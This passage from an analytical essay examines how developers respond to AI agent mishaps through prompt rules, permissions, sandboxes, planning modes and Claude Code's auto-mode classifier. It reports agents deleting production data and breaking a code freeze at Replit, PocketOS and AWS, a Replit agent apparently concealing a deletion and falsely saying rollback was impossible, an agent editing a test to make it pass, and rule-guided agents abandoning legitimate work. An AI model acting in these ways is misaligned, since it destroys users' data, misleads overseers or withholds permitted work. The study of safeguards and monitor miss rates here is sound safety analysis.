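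Anthropic changed the prompt here, although it can retrain its model whenever it chooses. This shows that it expected Opus 5 to handle these conversations better with instructions than without them. It doesn't show that Anthropic considers the prompt the right permanent place for the norms. Anthropic wrote that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with similar problems in the earlier Claude Fable 5, and that it was also working on them in training. The prompt was at least partly a way to release a model before its training was as good as the company wanted.

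A change to the system prompt also applies only to the product that uses that prompt. Other companies that use Opus 5 through Anthropic's programming interface write their own prompts or use none, and Anthropic can only encourage them to add similar safeguards. If the model's good behaviour depends partly on its maker's prompt, the shop's agent may behave worse than the model its staff know from the chat product.

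### Rules learned from failed runs

People write most prompt rules after seeing something go wrong. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, automated this process for coding agents. They extracted the wrong action, the situation in which the agent took it, and what followed from each of 461 records of failed runs. They then turned these findings into rules, each specifying when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, what to do instead, and at which stage of the work.

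In one of Dai and Wang's examples, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent changes a failing test to make it pass. The resulting rule forbids altering a test to get past a failure, unless the task is to correct the test, and directs the agent to fix the program and run the test again. After merging overlapping rules, they had 15. The agent loads only those that fit the kind of work it is about to do, since the full set would lengthen the text and distract from the task. The rules are not in the permanent system prompt, but they work the same way. They add text for the model to read but do not change its permissions or block any action.

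Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 new tasks, running each three times with the rules and three times without. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction, along with ordinary work that the agent should still complete.

| Result, as a share of 300 runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
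|---|---|---|
| The agent took at least one improper action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| The agent handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| The agent completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| The agent refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| The agent did everything right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules clearly helped, and they added about 2.5% to the cost of each run. They also introduced a new fault. In almost a fifth of the runs, the agent gave up work it could have done safely, often after it had met the trap. One would expect this from an agent that obeys without enough judgement, because it takes a rule against one step as a reason to stop altogether. Stopping early does not account for all of the improvement, however. The reviewers credited the rules with preventing improper actions in 129 runs, and in 100 of these the agent lost no legitimate work.

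Several features of the test suggest that gains would be smaller elsewhere. Dai and Wang took the new tasks from the same collection as the failures they used to derive the rules, and all the test runs used one software project. The three reviewers could also see which runs had the rules, because the rules appeared in the records, so their close agreement could still reflect a bias from shared expectations. Every task included a trap, so the 69% is not an ordinary failure rate.

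Even if the results hold up fully, they describe an agent that still does something improper in more than a quarter of difficult runs. The shop should not give such an agent unrestricted access to customers' records, however good its written rules are.

### Is a prompt rule only a request?

The main objection to fixing an agent through its prompt is that the agent can still do what the new rule forbids, so the fix fails whenever the model overlooks, misreads or overrides the rule. Replit's agent, for instance, deleted a customer's database during a code freeze, when it had instructions to change nothing. A developer that responds to such a failure with another instruction is again relying on the model to follow instructions.

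This objection is strong when a single violation could cause serious harm and code could prevent it. If the shop's agent never needs to delete production data, the developer can remove its permission to do so and has little reason to rely on a sentence in the system prompt. The sentence may still be useful, since it can keep the agent from wasting time on attempts that the permission system will refuse.

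The objection is weaker where code cannot express the norm. Dai and Wang's rule about tests is an example, because the same edit to the same file is cheating in one task and the assigned work in another. A permission rule could make all test files read-only, but the agent could not then correct a faulty test. Access rules also cannot keep a chatbot from speculating about a distressed person's diagnosis. Other ways to get a model to follow such norms, such as training or human review, can fail too.

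A written rule is also quick to change and easy to read. Because xAI had published Grok's prompt, reporters could find the new lines about political incorrectness and ask whether they had contributed to the failure in July. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. But the published text is useful only if it matches what the model receives, and xAI said old instructions had entered through another piece of software.

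It is hard to find clear examples from 2026 of a developer announcing a new prompt rule in response to a mishap by its tool-using agent. Anthropic's changes to the claude.ai prompt come close, but they concern a chat product, and Anthropic made them before the release. Developers may make more of these fixes than is publicly known, because a company that delivers its prompts from its own servers, as OpenAI does for Codex, can change them without users noticing. A company whose agent has destroyed a customer's data also has a commercial reason not to announce that its fix was an instruction not to do it again.

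An announced prompt edit, like any quick first fix, shows little about what a company believes. It shows more if the company could easily have blocked the action in code but months later still keeps the rule only in the prompt. When the harm is as serious as the loss of a customer's database, that would suggest the company is quite confident that the model will obey, or else not very concerned about the harm.

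## What does a developer assume when it changes permissions or builds a sandbox?

A developer that does not want to rely on the model to obey a rule can make the agent unable to break it. The shop's developer can do this by adding an access rule, withholding a credential or running the agent in a separate environment.

### How a limit stops a command

The system that receives a command can enforce an access rule. The shop can give the agent its own account on the production database, with permission to read and add records but not delete them. If the agent sends a delete command, the database checks the account's permissions and returns an error. This is stronger than a harness rule that matches text, because the database checks the operation itself, however the agent words the command.

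Withholding a credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that programs use as a password), stops the agent earlier, at the login, unless it can get another credential.

Separating environments changes what the agent's command reaches. Each app on Replit now has a development database for building and a production database for live data. According to Replit's documentation, programs find either one under the name DATABASE_URL, which leads to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. An agent that deletes everything in the database it finds under that name in a session destroys only development data.

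A developer that changes permissions or builds a sandbox assumes that it can write the norm as a limit on access. For example, "Do not delete production data" becomes "this account cannot delete from this database". The developer has to know in advance which data needs protection, and the agent has to be able to do its work without the forbidden access. If so, the limit holds whether the model is careful, confused or unaware of the norm.

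The developer still has to trust the people who set up the accounts and wrote the code. If they left a gap, the model's conduct matters again, as it did when Claude Mythos Preview got around access restrictions in training.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, the business community he founded. He was "vibe coding", or describing a program in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack, so Replit could not retrain the models itself.

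SaaStr gives the customer's account. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept changing code. When its database queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands and deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had not realized that the app used a single database for development and live data.

SaaStr says the agent then tried to conceal the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier state was impossible because it had destroyed all versions. But Lemkin wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback worked.

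The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it doubts that a hastily built test project should be called "production". But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. On 20 July he announced several remedies, and he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of Replit's blog, lists further changes from that month.

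| Part of the mishap | Replit's remedy | What the remedy relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live records | Separate development and production databases | Program code |
| The agent said that rollback was impossible | The agent consults Replit's documentation before answering | The model's use of correct information |
| Lemkin had to recover the data | More complete checkpoints and one-click restoring | Program code, and a user who knows about it |
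| The agent broke the code freeze | A planning mode, still in development at the time | The user's choice of mode |
| The agent tried to conceal the deletion, according to SaaStr | None announced | Not applicable |

Replit's remedy for the freeze was weaker than its remedy for the deletion, although a freeze is also easy to write as a limit on access. Replit could have added a switch that makes the whole project read-only until the user turns it off. But SaaStr says Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible and that a planning mode would not enforce one either.

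Replit treated the false claim about rollback as ignorance when it directed the agent to the documentation. This is plausible, because SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack found the correct answer in Replit's quick-start guide, which said that a rollback also reverts database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer or had not known about the recovery options.

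An agent that doesn't know whether a rollback will work can say so, but Replit's agent gave a definite and false answer. With better documentation, the agent would know about rollbacks, but it could still invent an answer about something else it doesn't know. Replit could have measured this by asking the agent about undocumented features and counting how often it said it didn't know. Better documentation also wouldn't address the alleged concealment, since the agent's own commands were presumably still in the text it was working from.

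### "Should never be possible"

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He was promising a platform on which the agent cannot delete live data even if it tries. He also said that separate databases would prevent such deletions "categorically", which no change to a prompt or to a model's training could do. An agent could still ignore a freeze and wipe the development database without breaking Masad's promise.

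This is weak evidence of what Masad thought about the agent's conduct. He was writing to worried customers over a weekend, and a company that runs another firm's model can promise little about the model's behavior. But his sentence implies criticism of Replit's own design. If the deletion should never have been possible, part of the fault lay with the shared database, which Replit had chosen to make changes simple. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* describes the separation as a move to standard development practice.

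The protection is also less absolute than Masad's word suggests. The agent cannot modify the production database directly and can only read a copy of it. But when the user publishes the app, Replit applies the structural changes the agent made in development, such as deleted columns, to the production database. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and asks for approval. The data still depends on the user's attention at this step, because if the agent has renamed a column and the user fails to confirm the new name, publishing drops the column's data.

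The separation also took time to reach every app. Under Replit's older system, an app, its copy and the published versions of both all used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident.

### PocketOS: one deletion and three suppliers

Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so it could repair everything except the model. Responsibility was more divided on 24 April 2026, when an agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a hosting company, stored the data.

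In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which he founded. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found a credential that did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. A single request removed the live data and the backups in nine seconds.

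When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted an instruction never to run destructive "git" commands, which change a project's recorded history, unless the user explicitly asks. Crane calls this a confession. A model's explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, but this one suggests that the instruction was in its input and did not prevent the deletion. The instruction did not literally cover storage volumes, but an agent with good judgement would have applied the same caution to them.

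Of the three suppliers, Railway made the best-documented changes. The company explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that its dashboard for human users already delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, while its API, the interface through which programs send requests, deleted volumes at once. Railway extended the delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. It also recovered PocketOS's data, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

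A delay of this kind gives a person two days to undo the agent's command rather than stopping it, so somebody has to notice the loss in that time. A car rental firm would almost certainly notice that its bookings had vanished, but it might not notice the loss of an archive in time.

Railway knew about the gap before the incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, another customer asked for help after deleting a volume through the API on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as documented. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab shows that Railway's code could already delete volumes immediately or after a delay, so the repair extended an existing feature. This helps explain how Railway made it within days.

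Crane says that every Railway token has full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that the company offers narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but admits that the token creation process did not make the choice clear. Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where a token works, whereas Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains. Railway promised to review the design, a much weaker remedy than the delay it had already added.

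Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents the delay as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". The rule is the same for both, so it is weak evidence of Railway's opinion of AI models. Abdelwahab, however, writes that a person knows why they are running a command, while an agent works from its interpretation of the task, which can drift. He also says that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help.

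He is more confident about Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. This claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools can still include a harmful one. The agent at PocketOS also caused the damage by going around the routes Railway had designed for safety, and an agent could bypass the newer connection in the same way as long as a powerful token remains on the programmer's disk.

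Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports any change by Cursor or Anthropic. Either company may still have made one, since Crane wrote a day after the deletion and Abdelwahab was describing his own company's product. Cursor could have stopped its agent from using credentials it found in unrelated files, or required approval for requests to hosting companies. Anthropic could have trained later models to ask before deleting anything, perhaps without announcing it. Mallett wrongly describes Cursor as a product that Anthropic operates. If that were true, one company could have changed both the harness and the model.

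Crane put most of the blame on Cursor and Railway and left the model's responsibility for later. He argued that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the companies whose systems agents connect to must enforce the rules. Railway is the right place to enforce a rule against deleting volumes, because it receives every such request, whichever agent sends it. But Railway can't tell whether the customer wanted a request that carries a valid token.

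### The disputed disruption at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an AI agent had caused a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes without supervision. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild an environment, and customers lost a service for 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

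Amazon called the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that by default Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

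The Financial Times also described a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon denied that this incident had affected AWS, and later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Despite Amazon's tone, the two accounts of the December disruption agree that somebody had too much access and that an AI tool was involved. Amazon says the AI's involvement was a coincidence, because the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. That is true, but the excessive permissions only made the damage possible, and something still had to choose a destructive action. If Kiro made that choice, its judgement was also a cause. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the product.

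Amazon added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for access to production systems and, according to The Decoder, staff training. Correcting the wrongly configured role would have been enough if it had been the whole problem. Peer review also protects against bad decisions by people and agents whose access is correct, which suggests that Amazon was worried about more than the configuration. However, a large company may well tighten its general rules after any embarrassing failure. The Stack points out that Amazon did not define a "peer" or say whether the review covers access by agents.

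A similar dispute followed in March over Amazon's retail business. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, recounts a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this and said that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Such a rule would have been better evidence of Amazon's opinion of AI than the peer review, because it would have singled out AI-assisted work.

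### Do enforced rules reduce harm?

An agent without a password obviously can't log in, but developers also need to know whether they can write rules that block the harmful actions without blocking useful ones. Two studies from 2026 offer partial evidence.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that adds a new rule after each mishap. After every tool call that matches one of its triggers, the system checks whether the agent has caused harm, such as copying a password file into an open folder. If so, the agent repairs what it can and writes a rule describing the kind of plan that led to the harm. From then on, the system checks the agent's plans against the collected rules before any tool runs and blocks any plan that matches one.

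Xiao and colleagues tested these rules by running the same risky tasks in three rounds. The system had no blocking rules in the first round. In the second, it had rules drawn from the first and could add to or refine them as new incidents occurred. The agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote code, acted in a simulated household or used a web browser.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
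|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A few rules produced this large decline, but the system had encountered the same tasks before, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules work against new dangers. Each rule is a sentence in ordinary English. The agent's own model judges whether a plan matches the rule, and program code enforces the verdict. A developer that uses this method therefore still trusts the model to recognize a dangerous plan, but relies on code to stop it.

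Xiao and colleagues found no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but they counted tasks wrongly flagged as incidents, not good plans wrongly blocked. The checks made harmless tasks take about 40% longer. The method also needs a mishap before it can produce a rule, so the rule comes too late for the first victim if the damage can't be undone. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that many of the coding incidents, such as file deletions, are irreversible.

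In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) studied rules enforced by software tools that reject code for breaking certain conventions, such as by leaving the type of a value unclear. He prepared two versions of a Python program of about 500 lines, one with ordinary code and one that followed the strict conventions. He then had 11 backdoors (hidden malicious changes) added to the program, all of which passed the automatic checks. A small AI model, Gemma 4 e4b, reviewed the code function by function, with or without a tool for looking up documentation.

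| Backdoors found, out of 11 | Without the lookup tool | With the lookup tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 6 | 9 |
| Strict conventions | 9 | 10 |

The strict conventions and the tool together raised the share of backdoors found from 54.5% to 90.9%. The enforced rules did not block any of the 11 backdoors, because Winninger had chosen ones they could not catch. But the rules made the code clearer, so the reviewer noticed more of its flaws. The reviewer also raised some false alarms on the strict version but none on the ordinary one.

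This result is preliminary, as Winninger says. The total gain is four backdoors, and an earlier test with a different way of questioning the reviewer gave the opposite result. In that test, the reviewer found 5 of 8 backdoors in ordinary code and 4 of 8 in the strict version with the tool. The experiment did not test passwords, sandboxes or database permissions. It supports the narrower claim that enforced rules can make it easier to check for problems they don't prevent.

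### Does a sandbox mean distrust?

Companies also restrict engineers they trust. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production without review, "AI or not". Lemkin recalled in his posts about Replit that the first rule his own technical chief taught him was never to touch the production database. An employer that enforces this rule usually considers its staff honest and competent, but knows that good engineers make mistakes, that thieves steal passwords, and that one wrong command can do more harm than years of extra convenience are worth.

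Winninger argues that methods developed for large teams of people, such as access control and network policies, transfer directly to coding agents. If he is right, a developer that puts an agent in a sandbox may only be extending to it the rules it normally applies to people. Companies also add such limits when no mishap has occurred. Barbaste and colleagues found that during one quarter of 2026, rules of behaviour moved from the text of prompts into configuration in the agent products they compared.

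The comparison with people has limits. An engineer who deletes a database may lose their job and will remember it, whereas an agent starts its next session with the same weights. Engineers also tend to gain access as they prove reliable, and SaaStr recommends the same for agents. But all sessions that run on one model share its weaknesses, so a good record in one company's project is limited evidence about the next.

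A limit suggests special distrust of AI if it is stricter for the agent than for a person doing the same job. Railway's delay applies to every program that calls its API and matches the rule for people on the dashboard. According to Amazon's statement, its peer review applies to anyone who needs production access. Neither limit singles out AI. Replit's limit is stricter for the agent, which can't modify production data at all, while users can edit it by hand after changing a setting. But the user owns the data, so it is fairer to compare the agent with a hired contractor, whom many owners would also keep out of the live database.

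A limit can also let a developer give the agent more freedom. With separate development and production databases, the agent can restructure or wipe the development database without asking, and the user only has to check the result before publishing, whereas a careful user with one shared database would have had to check every database command the agent ran. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit presented the separation as a way to build trust and make experiments safer, and planned to let the agent help move data into production later. This is a company's description of its own product, but the plan would make little sense if Replit wanted to keep its agent tightly restricted.

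A sandbox is evidence that the developer doesn't consider the model perfect. What the agent may do inside the sandbox gives a better idea of how much the developer trusts it. A developer that still requires approval for each command probably expects frequent mistakes, while one that lets the agent work alone for hours expects mistakes to be rare or easy enough to repair.

### Norms that access rules cannot express

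If Railway had offered a token that worked only in staging, and PocketOS had used it, the agent would have encountered the same credential mismatch, made the same guess and deleted a staging volume. PocketOS would have lost some test data, and Crane would have had no reason to write about it. But the agent would still have deleted a volume without being told to, when it should have asked first.

A stricter token could also have blocked that deletion. But staging exists so that programmers can break and rebuild things, and sometimes deleting a volume is the right repair. Whether it was right here depended on what the user meant by "fix this", which no list of permissions contains. A developer can have a person or a second model, such as the action classifier in Claude Code, judge each deletion, but the developer then relies on that judge to work out what the user wanted.

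Access rules can't make an agent honest either. Replit's agent needed no special permission to tell Lemkin that his data was gone. Replit can show restore points on the screen so that users don't have to rely on the agent's word about them, but that guards against only one false statement.

Tact raises the same difficulty. If the shop asks its agent to write to customers whose records it has lost, an access rule can control which addresses the agent may use and whether the letter goes out without approval, but it can't make the agent apologize properly or leave out an advertisement for the shop's loyalty card. A person who approves the letters can correct these faults, but only by reading each letter and knowing what a tactful one looks like.

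## What does a developer assume when it adds a mode to the product?

Jason Lemkin declared a code freeze and relied on Replit's agent to keep to it, but the agent went on changing code. Replit responded with a planning mode, in which the user decides once, before the work begins, whether the agent may act. With approval prompts, the user decides at every step, and in Claude Code's auto mode an action classifier decides instead of the user. The developer has to assume that the user or the classifier will decide well, even after many commands.

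### Planning before acting

Fortune quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company had heard the "code freeze" pain "loud and clear". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* listed the lack of a planning mode as one of the product's gaps, because users could discuss ideas with the agent only where it could damage live code. Replit (2025) announced Plan mode on 5 September, about seven weeks after the deletion.

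According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, the user selects the mode beside the chat box, and the agent then answers questions and lists tasks in order without changing the app's code or data. When the user clicks "Start building", the agent switches to Build mode and carries out the tasks. Sawers (2025) says the mode is meant to keep the assistant in the role of an adviser.

This covers a freeze only while the user wants no changes at all. A user who wants the agent to repair one page and leave the rest alone has to let it build and trust it to stay within the plan. Replit's documentation describes no check that holds the agent to the approved tasks.

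The developer also assumes that the switch for the mode works. Before a fix that Replit (2026) announced on 3 April, the product "silently ignored" users who turned on Plan mode after the first message of a conversation. These users could think the agent was only planning when it was free to build. The model may have behaved well in these sessions, since the fault was in Replit's code.

Replit may now be moving away from the separate mode. Its *Plan vs Build mode* advises users to ask for a plan in plain language and to ask the agent to wait before implementing it. But other Replit documentation still describes a Plan toggle, so Replit has not clearly dropped the mode. Like Lemkin, a user who follows the plain-language advice relies on the agent to obey an instruction to wait. Replit may think current models obey such instructions reliably, or it may have noticed that users prefer typing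 to choosing modes.

Claude Code also has a planning mode, which at the end of 2025 seems to have consisted mostly of instructions to the model. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, examined the implementation and found that entering the mode gave the model a prompt forbidding edits, with repeated reminders. He had expected the tools to become read-only, but the file-editing tool stayed available, and he could find no enforcement beyond the prompt and reminders. If he was right, the mode depended on the model following instructions, just as any rule in a system prompt does.

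Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that edits now stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to skip all permission checks. Anthropic may have added the block after Ronacher wrote, but he normally worked with the checks off, so he may have seen the exception. The screen would have shown "plan mode" either way, so a user could not have told from the label whether the software was blocking edits or the model was just following an instruction not to make them.

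### Approval prompts and the user's attention

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked the user before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave 97%, and added that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

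Most commands that an agent proposes are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so someone who reads every one might still approve 97% of them. The figure therefore does not prove carelessness. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because a user who rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" may only want a different design. Still, a plan comes once, in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about, while permission prompts come by the dozen or the hundred and interrupt other work. People are unlikely to give both the same attention.

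Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to pre-approve shell commands (commands typed to the operating system), and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with OpenAI's Codex, where frustrated users switch to full access, write overly permissive rules or approve commands they don't understand.

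A developer that adds an approval prompt assumes that a person will consider each action. Some users respond to the prompt by removing themselves from the decision, so the developer may get less protection than it planned.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as an option in March 2026, and the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a "middle path" between constant prompts and no checks. Anthropic had in mind mishaps from its own internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of development) from a shared repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run structural changes on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager actions, which are steps an agent takes to help the user that go beyond what the user authorized.

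An action in auto mode goes through up to four steps:

1. The harness checks the permission rules, and in most cases a matching rule settles the matter. It sets aside allow rules so broad that dangerous commands would never reach the classifier, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode.
2. The harness lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further review, with exceptions for certain protected files. Anthropic's reason is that users can review such edits through version control, the software that records a project's changes.
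3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The first stage answers only whether to block the action, without reasoning about it, and its instructions are to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same material, reasons through it and makes the final decision.

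The original classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removed the results of tool calls because an attacker's instructions would arrive in them. A separate check scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. The current version of the classifier also receives the project's file of written instructions.

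Withholding tool results from the classifier makes some mistakes harder for it to catch. Suppose the shop's agent runs in auto mode. Its changes to the script that looks for old test accounts aren't reviewed, but the classifier checks the command that deletes the accounts. If the command names the production database, the classifier can compare that with a request about test accounts. If the database's name reveals nothing, the classifier has little basis for judging the command, because it can't see the query results that contained real customers' orders. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation when an agent acts on a job that the user never named, since the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up.

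Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, but this made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record gave the agent's framing more influence. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorized the action, which is a narrower test than whether the action would serve the user's goal. Its instructions treat everything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than authorization.

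In this design, a classifier helps enforce an instruction like Lemkin's. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that a condition has been met. In July 2025, only the agent read the freeze instruction. The restriction can still be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee. The classifier also doesn't check ordinary edits inside the project, so a deny rule or the planning mode is better for freezing the code itself.

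When the classifier blocks an action, the harness returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith by looking for a safer way to proceed, not a way around the block. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the manual prompts return. The design still relies on the acting model's dispositions, because each block stops only one action. Whether the agent then gives up a harmful aim depends on how it takes the refusal, and the two limits only restrict how long it can persist.

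Anthropic has since relaxed one part of this. In March, a run with no person present ended when it reached either limit. In the current version, the harness still blocks the action but lets the agent continue. Anthropic now says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. It apparently regards most of them as the classifier's mistakes and has become less worried about an agent that keeps running into them.

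### The tests of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, a small set of real overeager actions, and artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. Its errors are either false blocks, which stop harmless actions, or misses, which let dangerous ones through.

| Classifier | False blocks in 10,000 real actions | Misses in 52 real overeager actions | Misses in 1,000 artificial data leaks |
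|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 classified actions, the first stage alone would stop about 17 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about 0.8 (200 × 0.004), and usually the agent would only have to try another way. To get fewer of these false stops, Anthropic accepted missing more than twice as many overeager actions.

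The 17% is rough because it comes from about nine misses among 52 actions. From sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the 52 from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

How much harm a 17% miss rate allows depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 classified actions is overeager. In 10,000 actions the agent makes ten such attempts, and between one and two get through. If it makes ten times as many attempts, about 17 get through. The classifier blocks about five in six attempts in both cases, but the acting model's dispositions determine how many it makes. A developer that accepts this miss rate must believe that its agent rarely attempts such things, or that its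 users would otherwise have no check at all.

Anthropic argues partly from the second belief. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), the classifier took this to cover overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that was better overall. A second model can misjudge how much a vague request permits, just as the first can. The agent at PocketOS faced the same difficulty with a storage volume.

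### Paid testers and the classifier

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but Anthropic didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

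The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Adding a tired person's review to the classifier seems to achieve almost nothing. Only six of the commands that testers stopped would have passed the classifier, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

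These results may not fully apply to a programmer at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no customers to lose and no database they had spent months filling. An owner would presumably check prompts more carefully, though the bypassed prompts in real sessions suggest that many owners don't. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and they replaced a prompt that had belonged to the task, so the classifier would seldom have found anything in the user's messages that authorized them. Its misses in March mostly involved requests that seemed to authorize the action. The 89% may therefore overstate how well the classifier does in real work, and the 13.6% may understate how well attentive users do, but either effect seems unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

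Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest tasks. Those sessions would then contain more harm even if both modes protected equally well.

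Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests in its announcement, and it had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. It reports that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. The results are detailed enough to take seriously, but independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison with people working on their own code.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The company says that it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data cover only Claude Code. Programmers can usually undo changes with version control, but someone who asks an assistant to tidy a mailbox may not have that protection, and outsiders still don't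 know how well the classifier handles such tasks.

### Trust in a second model

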